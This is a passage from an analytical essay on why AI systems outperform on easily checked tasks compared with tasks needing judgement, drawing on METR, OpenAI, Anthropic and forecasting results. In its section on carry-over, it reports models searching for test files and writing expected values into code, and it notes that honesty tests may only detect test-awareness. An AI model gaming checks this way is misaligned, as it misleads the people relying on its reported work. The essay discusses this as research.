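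OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from November, estimates how often agents succeed on the work its own researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. At face value, agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly three hours, while on METR's tasks they did so at about a week, more than ten times longer. Greenblatt had estimated in the spring that horizons on AI companies' internal tasks were only two or three times shorter than on METR's. The comparison between OpenAI's and METR's figures is rough because they may cover different models and define success differently.

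Like Wei, the writer Ramez Naam observes that benchmarks favour tasks with clear checks, and he thinks this explains the gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But it similarly warned that the index behind this finding covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

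OpenAI's breakdown by type of work does not fit a simple divide between checkable and uncheckable tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists other success rates from the same report, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If only ease of checking mattered, we would expect code to score above communication.

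One possible explanation is that code is not always easy to verify, since checking code that runs a large model can require expensive experiments on many computers. Another is that judgements of success may be more lenient for a written update than for a program that has to run. If so, the figures understate AI's lead on checkable work, because a poor result is easier to count as a success when the task is harder to check.

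### Four explanations for the lead

To explain the lead, Wei and Karpathy emphasise the extra practice that automatic scoring allows in training. If this is the main cause, a model should do well on tasks like those it practised even when it can't check its answer, as with a competition problem whose answer key it never sees. It should struggle on unfamiliar kinds of work, even when given a good test. Developers could then extend the lead by building more practice tasks with automatic scores.

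Greenblatt thinks a second advantage matters more. A model that can check its own work can repeatedly try something, see what fails and fix it. He compares tasks that a model can readily check itself, tasks that developers can score in training but the model cannot easily check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops much more from the first kind to the second than from the second to the third. This is his impression from working with the models, not the result of a controlled experiment.

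METR's tasks give it some support. METR scores its time-horizon tasks automatically, and developers could train models on similar ones. If being able to score a task in training were the whole explanation, it would be surprising for a model's horizon to be 20 times longer on Greenblatt's tasks than on METR's.

A simple model shows how self-checking could produce a gap this large. Suppose that an AI makes mistakes that would ruin a project at a constant rate of *λ* per hour of human-equivalent work, and that it catches and repairs a share *c* of them. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then e^(−*λ*(1−*c*)*t*), which makes its 50% horizon

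*h* = ln 2 / (*λ*(1 − *c*))

Compared with catching no mistakes, catching 75% of them makes the horizon 4 times as long, catching 95% makes it 20 times as long, and catching 99% makes it 100 times as long. Once a model catches most mistakes, small improvements in catching them therefore lengthen the horizon a lot. Greenblatt similarly argues that horizons on these tasks are growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling easier than the one before.

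If self-checking is the main cause, a model should do much worse on the same task when researchers take away its tests or stop it running its code. It should also do well on unfamiliar tasks that come with good tests, and do better with a larger budget, because it can keep making repairs. The performance fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* suggest that a checkable task gives a model this advantage only if the model, or the person directing it, sets up a check. The agents could have measured whether their changes helped, but rarely included a test that did so.

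A commenter on Greenblatt's post put more weight on how easily the work splits into parts. Someone rebuilding a program can pick one failing test, look at how the original behaves and fix that part without understanding the rest. The commenter imagined a very large team whose members each work on the project only briefly, and asked how long each person would need. For the projects Greenblatt describes, that might be a few days or a week. On this view, AI completes a year's work by making many small contributions, and has not learned to carry out a year-long project as one person would.

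Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought it reasonably likely that the horizon on this definition would be only a few days. But he pointed out that an AI with such a short horizon could still have large effects, because companies could run many copies of it. He also expects AIs to become especially good at leaving notes for one another and picking up where another copy stopped, which would let them divide up work that human teams could not.

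If dividing the work is what matters, AI should do badly on projects whose parts depend closely on each other, even when a reliable test exists for the whole. Greenblatt's examples of software that is hard to build piece by piece include systems that run on many computers at once. The explanation also predicts poor code and many mistakes in whatever the tests don't cover. The commenter thought that AI-built copies of existing programs already showed roughly this pattern, and the low-quality code in Greenblatt's two projects is consistent with it.

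The last explanation is that the tasks need few new ideas. Greenblatt's estimate of a 20-fold gap applies only to tasks that people can complete with ideas already on the internet. He also tried an AI research task that was easy to check but involved improving something experts had already optimised. The agents made a few days' to a little over a week's progress on it, compared with at least three months' on the software projects. They were poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. This is only one task, but it suggests that being easy to check is not enough when the solution requires an idea the model does not have.

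A need for ideas could also explain why AI is so unreliable on long tasks. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on easily checked software tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. Another commenter pointed out that this is hard to explain if a task is a chain of steps with the same small chance of failure at each. In that case the 50% horizon should be only about 6.6 times as long as the 90% horizon:

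ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6

A year is about 250 working days, so the ratio of a year to a day would be far larger. The commenter suggested that some tasks contain a "trap", a part that needs an idea or a judgement the model can't supply. Greenblatt agreed that some of the tasks include a part that tends to be hard for AI. More attempts and better tests would not help much with such a part, and it could stop an otherwise easy project.

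Greenblatt's software projects had all four advantages. They resembled work that developers can train on, came with good tests, split into parts and needed few new ideas. His runs therefore can't show how much each advantage contributed. A better test would change one at a time, for example by giving a model the same project with and without access to the tests, or by comparing two equally checkable projects, only one of which is easy to divide. If most of the lead comes from self-checking, more scored practice on hard-to-verify work would close only a small part of the gap, because the model still couldn't spot its mistakes while working.

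### Do pass-or-fail scores hide steady gains?

Alternatively, AI may be improving at hard-to-verify work more steadily than these measurements suggest. Someone judging whether a model's research idea is good enough to use will say "no" to both a poor idea and one that nearly works, so the judgment misses the improvement between them. The LessWrong experiment on twelve models, mentioned earlier, shows how this can happen.

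Its author asked each model to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI debate. In the original, a small judge program identifies a handwritten digit from only six pixels of the image. Two players take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The author listed 14 requirements that a correct version must meet and gave each model three attempts.

The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but the ability looked sudden on a pass-or-fail measure because almost every attempt failed until GPT-5. GPT-4 Turbo filled in the hardest parts with placeholder code. GPT-4.1 and o3 produced versions that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two players cooperate instead of compete. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded. The author also argues that in 2023 the task would have looked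 impossible to train on, because no attempt was good enough for a test to tell better attempts from worse ones.

The same could be true of the tests of AI ability that METR's staff found useless. To find out, METR would need to score the designs from several generations of models on a finer scale. Still, the debate experiment was an unusually favourable case, because it reproduced a published method that the author could turn into a list of requirements. Nobody can write such a list for a research idea whose value won't be clear for years.

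In METR's March 2026 study, the share of solutions that reviewers would accept hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. But many solutions that would have failed the automatic tests now failed only on code quality, an improvement that the acceptance rate does not capture. Even when METR counted a solution as a success if reviewers thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models scored only about half as well as they did on the tests.

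It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The models' scores from reviewers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their scores on the tests, but METR calls this weak evidence. When METR looked only at models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could also have been shrinking.

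## Does skill learned on checkable tasks carry over to judgement?

Models might acquire judgement while practising other tasks, so the gap between checkable work and judgement could close even if nobody finds a way to check judgement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects this and thinks it has already started. Bowkis and colleagues think the progress so far has a simpler explanation. Controlled experiments show that some skill carries over, but they have mostly tested this on work that people can readily judge.

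### Amodei's argument from pretraining

In February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why companies were building so many separate practice tasks, such as exercises in using Slack, if models would soon learn on the job as people do. Amodei answered by comparing two early OpenAI language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text, mostly fiction as he remembers it, and was poor at predicting other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web text and could do tasks nobody had prepared it for. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern and roughly estimate the next price.

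Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course. Companies began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. He argues that they do not need to cover every skill, because a model trained on enough different tasks will start to manage tasks it was not trained on. He told Patel that skill already carries over substantially from tasks with a check to tasks without one, but he gave no figures in that exchange.

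Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the rest to tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR gene editing, or writing a novel. If AI falls short on these tasks, he expects it to do all the verifiable work and much, but not all, of the rest.

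Patel thought the reservation implied doubt that models generalise as people do. He argued that people become good at things whether or not anyone can check the results, so if models did the same, it should not matter much which tasks can be checked. Amodei replied that he was almost sure because of the carry-over he had already seen.

Patel's inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Companies would concentrate on checkable practice even if skill carried over strongly to judgement, because that practice is cheap. It is also hard to say how good people are at uncheckable work, just as it is for models.

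The comparison with GPT-2 also has a weakness. Pretraining can use any text, since the next word is always available to score the model's prediction, so broadening the collection brought new kinds of text into training. Adding more checkable tasks to reinforcement learning does not bring in uncheckable ones. A model trained this way has to generalise to tasks that were left out because they can't be checked, whereas GPT-2 had to generalise from some kinds of web text to similar kinds.

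Amodei's account of reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem, because it includes subjective rewards, such as human ratings, as well as objective ones. But if a company trains a model on both and the model's essays improve, the improvement alone doesn't show which kind of training caused it.

### What could carry over, and what could go wrong

Working habits are the most plausible thing to carry over. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said that the first gains from this training come from drawing out abilities such as backtracking (abandoning a line of reasoning that isn't working). Planning before starting, looking for errors in a draft and considering several approaches should help with a business strategy as well as a geometry problem.

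Some of these habits may come from pretraining, with later practice only making them more frequent. Patel cited a study in which a model with only pretraining, given enough attempts, could answer questions as well as a version also trained with reinforcement learning. Douglas replied that the study probably used little reinforcement learning, and that Go and chess systems had learned things beyond human knowledge from wins and losses alone.

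The same habits may be much less useful when answers can't be checked. Backtracking works in mathematics because a wrong step tends to lead to a contradiction eventually. But a model choosing between two research projects can go back over its reasoning and find only another plausible argument.

Search has a similar limit. Suppose a model drafts 20 ideas whose quality follows a bell curve, and keeps the one it rates highest. If *r* is the correlation between its ratings and the ideas' true quality, the idea it keeps will on average be about 1.87*r* standard deviations better than a typical one. With *r* = 0.9 the gain is about 1.7 standard deviations, and with *r* = 0.2 it is less than 0.4. Practice on mathematics may teach a model to produce many candidates, but choosing well among them requires the judgement that the practice was supposed to teach.

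Some habits learned on checkable tasks could do harm on tasks that need judgement. Training on problems with one right answer rewards a model for committing to a single conclusion, but a good adviser may need to explain why the question is badly posed. Douglas also described models that look for the test files and write the expected values into their code. A model that carried this habit over to a consultancy report would look for ways to make it seem finished.

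### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

The clearest way to measure carry-over is to train a model on one kind of task and test it on another. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) took Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, and trained copies of it only on mathematics. One copy learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Two others learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions.

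The copy that learned by reinforcement improved outside mathematics too. Its score rose from 60.4% to 87.8% on mathematics problems, from 29.7% to 40.6% on a coding test, from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions, and from 10.0% to 28.2% on answering questions in a conversation. It barely improved at following instructions (69.2% to 70.0%), but the copies that imitated solutions fell to about 42%. So besides improving some of the model's abilities, reinforcement learning did less damage to others.

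Huan and colleagues measure carry-over by calculating the relative gain on each test, (new score − old score) / old score, and averaging these gains within each group of tests. They divide each group's average by the average for mathematics. The result is 29% for a group of four tests that need little reasoning. Nearly nine-tenths of that group's gain comes from the conversation test, where an 18-point rise from a very low score counts as a 182% improvement. Without that test, the result is below 5%.

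Huan and colleagues also found that, on mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly changed the model's use of words such as "But" and "So", which link the steps of an argument. Imitation changed its use of many words, including some with no bearing on the problem. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens general reasoning habits. However, every test in the study had right answers, so the results show only that skill carries over from one checkable domain to others.

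A second experiment covered both checkable and open-ended tasks. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 5,000 questions each. The questions were either competition mathematics, mostly scientific questions from the web, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a check against a known answer or from a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer.

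They tested every copy on mathematics, code and open-ended requests. On the open-ended tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, an AI judge compares the model's reply with another system's, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
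| Web questions, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 80.4 | 80.5 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Training on mathematics made the model much better at open-ended requests, which no program can mark, even though it wasn't scored on any during training. Its gain was 45% as large as the gain from training directly on chat when measured on AlpacaEval, and 71% as large on Arena-Hard.

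The carry-over also seems to have stopped early. Moving from mathematics to a wider range of web questions added only a few points. Other researchers trained a model from the same starting point on 46 times as many web questions, and it scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the copy that practised mathematics. Given Amodei's argument, we would expect variety to help more, although these training runs were tiny compared with a leading company's.

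Much of the gain may have come from learning to answer a request fully and then stop, which is simpler than judgement. Pretraining alone does not teach a model to do this, but practice on almost any question might. If this explains the gain, more practice of the same kind would add little.

Skill carried over almost completely in the opposite direction. The copy trained only on chat, without an answer key, nearly matched the mathematics-trained copy on mathematics and code. Training on even 1,000 chat requests raised the mathematics score to 76.4. In this experiment, skill carried over better from judged tasks to checkable ones than the other way around. Whether AI judges can hold up under much heavier training is a separate question.

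The evidence that training on mathematics does harm is mixed. After further training on mathematics, a copy of the model already trained on chat scored nine points lower on AlpacaEval but no lower on Arena-Hard.

The size of all these effects depends on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced their judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the mathematics-trained copy's AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9 to 8.9 and the chat-trained copy's fell from 61.2 to 21.9, though the chat-trained copy still scored higher. They tested only single replies without extended reasoning, not the long projects where planning and self-correction should matter most.

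### Why better writing may prove little

People who expect skills to carry over often point out that models have become better at writing, although no program can grade an essay. Bowkis and colleagues, who consider writing easy to supervise, reply that companies can train models on it directly, using readers' ratings or the models' criticism of their own drafts. Such training would explain the improvement without any carry-over from mathematics or code.

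Yin and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Training on open-ended requests produced the largest gains on those requests. But the mathematics-trained copy also improved on them without any such training, so direct practice cannot explain all the gains.

The reply is strongest for tasks on which people judge badly. When a judge picks the better of two chat responses, readers can recognise the quality being judged. We can't infer from carry-over on that task whether the model would also get better at deciding, say, how far an experiment on one AI system applies to a more capable one. If reviewers share a wrong answer to that question, a model that learns to please them will adopt it.

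Douglas said in 2025 that people are quite bad at judging which answer is better and are biased towards longer ones. He also thought AI would help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work contains more steps that can be verified. This is compatible with Amodei listing a discovery like CRISPR among the uncertain cases. A laboratory can test whether a gene-editing method works, but no test can show in advance that an odd feature of bacteria is worth years of study.

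### Training proxies

Developers could try to design training so that skill carries over, rather than leaving it to chance. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which is what people want done, from a training proxy, which is an easier-to-supervise task that stands in for it. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of honesty tests that researchers have already run. Predictions are easy to score, and a model that predicts well may have learned what makes models behave honestly or dishonestly, which should help it design a new experiment.

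Any faults in the existing tests carry over to the proxy. For example, if existing honesty tests actually measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, a model could learn to predict their results very well while learning little about honesty. Its new experiments would then have the same fault.

A proxy works only if success on it correlates with success on the true task. Both that correlation and the model's skill must carry over from training to real use. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this step, because developers can keep training a model on the tasks it is given in use.

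The link between the proxy and the true task is harder to establish. Measuring it requires scoring the true task, and researchers use a proxy because they can't do that. They can measure the link on similar tasks where they know the answer, but must then assume that it also holds where they don't.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict it, so that nobody has to score the true task. The other is to get better at evaluating the true task through scalable oversight. If oversight became good enough, developers could also use it to train the model directly on the true task, although training on a proxy might still take fewer resources.

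### Forecasting, where the truth arrives late

Forecasts are harder to check than mathematics but easier than answers to questions that nobody can settle. A forecaster has to weigh incomplete evidence with no rule to follow, and nobody can tell when the forecast is made whether a 30% estimate was wise. But the outcome is later known, and scores over many questions distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

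AI has quickly improved at forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) writes that he no longer believes what he argued a year earlier, that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a stake in this conclusion. He reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled people on its benchmark.

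On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on a forecasting website, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, on questions about topics such as oil prices and limits on data centres. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AIs took the top two places. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours.

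The best human forecasters may not have entered, so the win does not show that AI has overtaken them. Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points a question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 94% of the time. The bots trailed by 20 points in spring 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

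These results are good evidence that AI can acquire a kind of judgement, but weaker evidence that the skill carried over from checkable tasks. In support of carry-over, Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) explains that an AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides its research. Nobody built the underlying model mainly to forecast.

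But forecasting is also easy to practise on old questions. Developers can repeatedly give a model only the information available before an event, score its forecast against what happened and adjust the instructions. AI companies do not publish full lists of their training tasks, so outsiders cannot rule out that the general models were also trained on forecasting.

Questions that can't be settled quickly are a better test of whether skill carries over. Alexander discusses several steps toward such questions in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, after talking to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. One is the conditional forecast, which estimates how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. When the institute tested this about a year earlier, AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The staff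 thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the best human forecasters. Skill at ordinary forecasting evidently did not fully carry over even to this closely related task.

Questions about cause are harder still, because nobody can observe what would have happened if, say, the other party had won. To get around this, the institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the outcome differs. Few researchers can wait decades to score a long-range forecast, and the Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting company, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but nobody has been able to test this rigorously.

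### An observation that would separate the two views

Amodei's view and that of Bowkis and colleagues are both consistent with a model getting better at essays, chat and short-range forecasts. Their predictions should differ on questions that most experts got wrong at the time and that were settled later. Examples might include a research method that reviewers dismissed but that then succeeded, or a popular one that failed. As with the completed projects that Bowkis and colleagues suggest using as tests, the answers would have to be newer than the model's training data.

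Researchers could train several copies of one model on checkable tasks of increasing variety, without human ratings, AI judges or anything close to the test questions. They would then ask each copy which methods would succeed and compare its answers with the experts' opinions at the time.

If Amodei is right, the copies with more varied practice should give more correct answers, including on the questions the experts got wrong. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, variety should help mainly where the experts were already reliable. Elsewhere, the copies would keep giving the experts' opinions, which they learned in pretraining.

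## Does judgement come from larger pretraining instead?

Reinforcement learning can improve a skill only if something can score it, but in pretraining a model can learn from any text, including referee reports, investment memos, court opinions and letters from editors to novelists. A larger model trained on more such text might acquire judgement even in fields where nothing can score its work. Progress on hard-to-verify tasks would then depend largely on how quickly companies can afford larger pretraining runs.

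### How predicting text could teach judgement

Suppose a referee report begins "The main weakness of this study is". A model that has learned only grammar will spread its probability over thousands of continuations, while one that has also learned about such studies can put more probability on the weakness an expert would name, and so make a smaller prediction error. Predicting experts well requires some of their knowledge, so training to reduce this error pushes the model to learn it.

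Pretraining may push a model only weakly toward expert judgement. If one word in a thousand depends on that judgement, and a better grasp of the subject doubles the probability the model gives to each of those words, the average of −log *p* over the text falls by only ln 2 / 1,000, or about 0.0007. A small model can reduce its error more by learning common facts and phrases. A larger model has more room for patterns that matter so rarely, which is a reason to expect judgement to improve with scale.

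Even a perfect predictor would reproduce mediocre judgement along with the good. Imagine that a fraction *s* of referees would point out a fatal flaw in a paper and the rest would miss it. If the model gives probability *p* to a report that mentions the flaw, its average error is

−*s* ln *p* − (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *p*)

which is smallest when *p* = *s*. If only 20% of referees would notice the flaw, the best predictor mentions it in 20% of the reports it writes.

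Clues in the text can narrow the range. A report with unusually sharp opening paragraphs probably comes from a strong referee, and a good predictor will continue it in the same way. So a large model may be able to imitate the best referees even if it doesn't by default. Later training can make it do so more often, as long as someone can recognise the better reports. That is easier than teaching judgement from nothing, because training only has to favour good reports the model can already produce. This training doesn't help when the whole profession is wrong, as most physicists were about the aether, because almost all the expert text contains the same mistake.

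### Greenblatt's claim about taste

Greenblatt, in his April post for Redwood Research, uses "taste" to mean making good choices when the right one isn't obvious. In his experience, AI has poor taste in many fields, and its taste is improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. His tentative explanation is that a model acquires taste in a field either from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in that field, and that taste carries over poorly between fields. For example, a model that has practised a lot of programming may get better at recognising good code without getting better at choosing biology experiments.

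Taste would then improve only as fast as pretraining does in areas where developers have done little reinforcement learning. Greenblatt guesses that pretraining progress is two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If he is right, taste in those areas would improve in a year as much as AI overall improves in four to six months.

He bases these estimates on working with the models and gives no measurements. When he tried to automate small AI safety projects, the biggest obstacle was that the AI made somewhat bad choices or thought a result was good when it wasn't. He often got round this by having it do the project far more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work. The claim about poor carry-over is also in tension with the experiment by Yin and colleagues, in which practice on mathematics improved a model's answers to open-ended requests. But answering a request well may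 take much less taste than choosing a research project.

Greenblatt expected especially fast pretraining progress in 2026 and thought poor taste might therefore soon become less of an obstacle. If he is right, a large step in pretraining should noticeably improve judgement, and judgement should lag when companies put their resources into reinforcement learning instead.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI took a large step in pretraining with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. The model did not reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, an earlier general model, and with o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. These are the percentages each got right:

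| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| Paid freelance coding jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. Its largest gains were in mathematics (27 points) and factual knowledge (24 points), and on factual knowledge it was also far ahead of o3-mini. Reasoning training improved mathematics far more than extra pretraining did. o3-mini did much better than GPT-4.5 on standard software problems but much worse on the freelance jobs. Perhaps paid jobs depend more on broad knowledge and on working out what a client wants, but one benchmark isn't enough to establish that.

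A program can score all five tests. For work without an answer key, OpenAI had people compare replies, and they preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the type of request. This is a modest gain for a much larger model. Fast Company Middle East quotes Karpathy, who tried the model early, as saying that everything was "a little bit better" in ways that were hard to point to, and that this capability comes "for free" from pretraining a bigger model.

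Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believed that OpenAI itself considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet. But OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, called GPT-4.5 proof that scaling still worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*.

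An outside estimate supports Chen. Meta released eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months, so they probably differed little in technique. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in pretraining. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and its scores were on or above the resulting trend. Pretraining still worked, but reasoning training could now raise the same scores with much less compute.

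None of this shows that pretraining improved judgement in particular, because OpenAI also changed the model's design and its later training. It trained GPT-4.5 with new techniques that used data from smaller models, and it credits those techniques with better understanding of nuance and more natural conversation. Those qualities would lead people to prefer its replies, so the preference results can't separate the effect of size from that of the new techniques.

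### A forecasting result that misled

For a while, forecasting seemed to offer better evidence. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 was the best language model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting test, ahead of several newer models, including some with heavy reasoning training. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Adjusted for question difficulty, the scores were 0.131 for GPT-4, 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

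However, half of the questions came from prediction markets and similar sites, and on the main leaderboard the prompt included the current market forecast. GPT-4.5 mostly copied that forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. On the other half, which came from data such as economic statistics, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the best language model.

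AI forecasting has since improved a great deal, but larger pretraining is only one possible cause. The leading system in July 2026 was Cassi AI's. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Its recent gains came partly from better ways to gather and organise evidence.

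### Why GPT-5 went the other way

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until late 2024 used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in later training. New reasoning techniques then let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, a company could cut its pretraining budget from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on later training. Using the new techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

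The ten-to-one exchange rate is a rough estimate, and Epoch AI says it depends on the benchmark. Most benchmarks have answers a program can check, so a company that made this trade might have kept its mathematics scores but lost some of the judgement a larger model would have had. This fits Greenblatt's account and could help explain why AI's lead on checkable software tasks turned out so much larger than he expected. But we would see the same lead if pretraining did nothing special for judgement and models had been trained more on checkable skills.

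A shortage of chips also contributed to the pause in pretraining. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to continue the earlier pattern of GPT models. Transformer reports You's estimate that a run of this size would have occupied around half of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for three months. In early 2025 the company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that pretraining was still producing gains.

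Larger pretraining alone didn't guarantee a better model. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the improved training methods its competitors had developed.

### Larger models in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, may be the next large step. Anthropic described a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that the model gained about eight points on a combined benchmark index in two months, a gain that took earlier models about six months.

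Greenblatt speculated that larger or better pretraining was a main cause, and that the run used around 10²⁷ operations. Leaks also suggested that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Opus. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend, as we might expect if the jump came from size. But Anthropic has attributed the gains to advances by its researchers and has not published the details. Forecasting AI Futures also notes that 10²⁷ operations is roughly in line with the long-run trend.

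We would also need to know whether judgement improved, and by how much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that comes close to measuring this. The company looked for moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, went in an unhelpful direction. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. According to a summary, *Anthropic recursive self improvement*, Opus 4.5 won 51% of 129 comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

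The 13 percentage point difference is about twice its standard error if we treat the two results as separate samples, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The test also favoured the models, since Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. There is also no common scale for comparing a rise from 51% to 64% with eight points on a benchmark index.

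A harder test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), gave a less encouraging result. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Opus 4.6, and 19 AI models then predicted which of two proposals the researchers preferred. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Every other model was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at long practical tasks.

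Greenblatt's account predicts this pattern if Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are strong mainly because of reinforcement learning. Fable 5's small lead might come from greater size, since Anthropic documented it together with Mythos 5, but Anthropic does not publish model sizes. Pretraining also can't be the only factor, because Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned as long as possible.

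The measure is weak. Before they discussed their scores, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by keeping only pairs on which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points out of five. They also found that models gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs it affected. Some of the models' low scores may therefore reflect a misunderstanding of the task.

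With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Measuring a score near 60% to within three points would take about 1,000 pairs. A larger version could properly test the pretraining hypothesis on models that differ in size but had the same later training, like the Llama 3 family.

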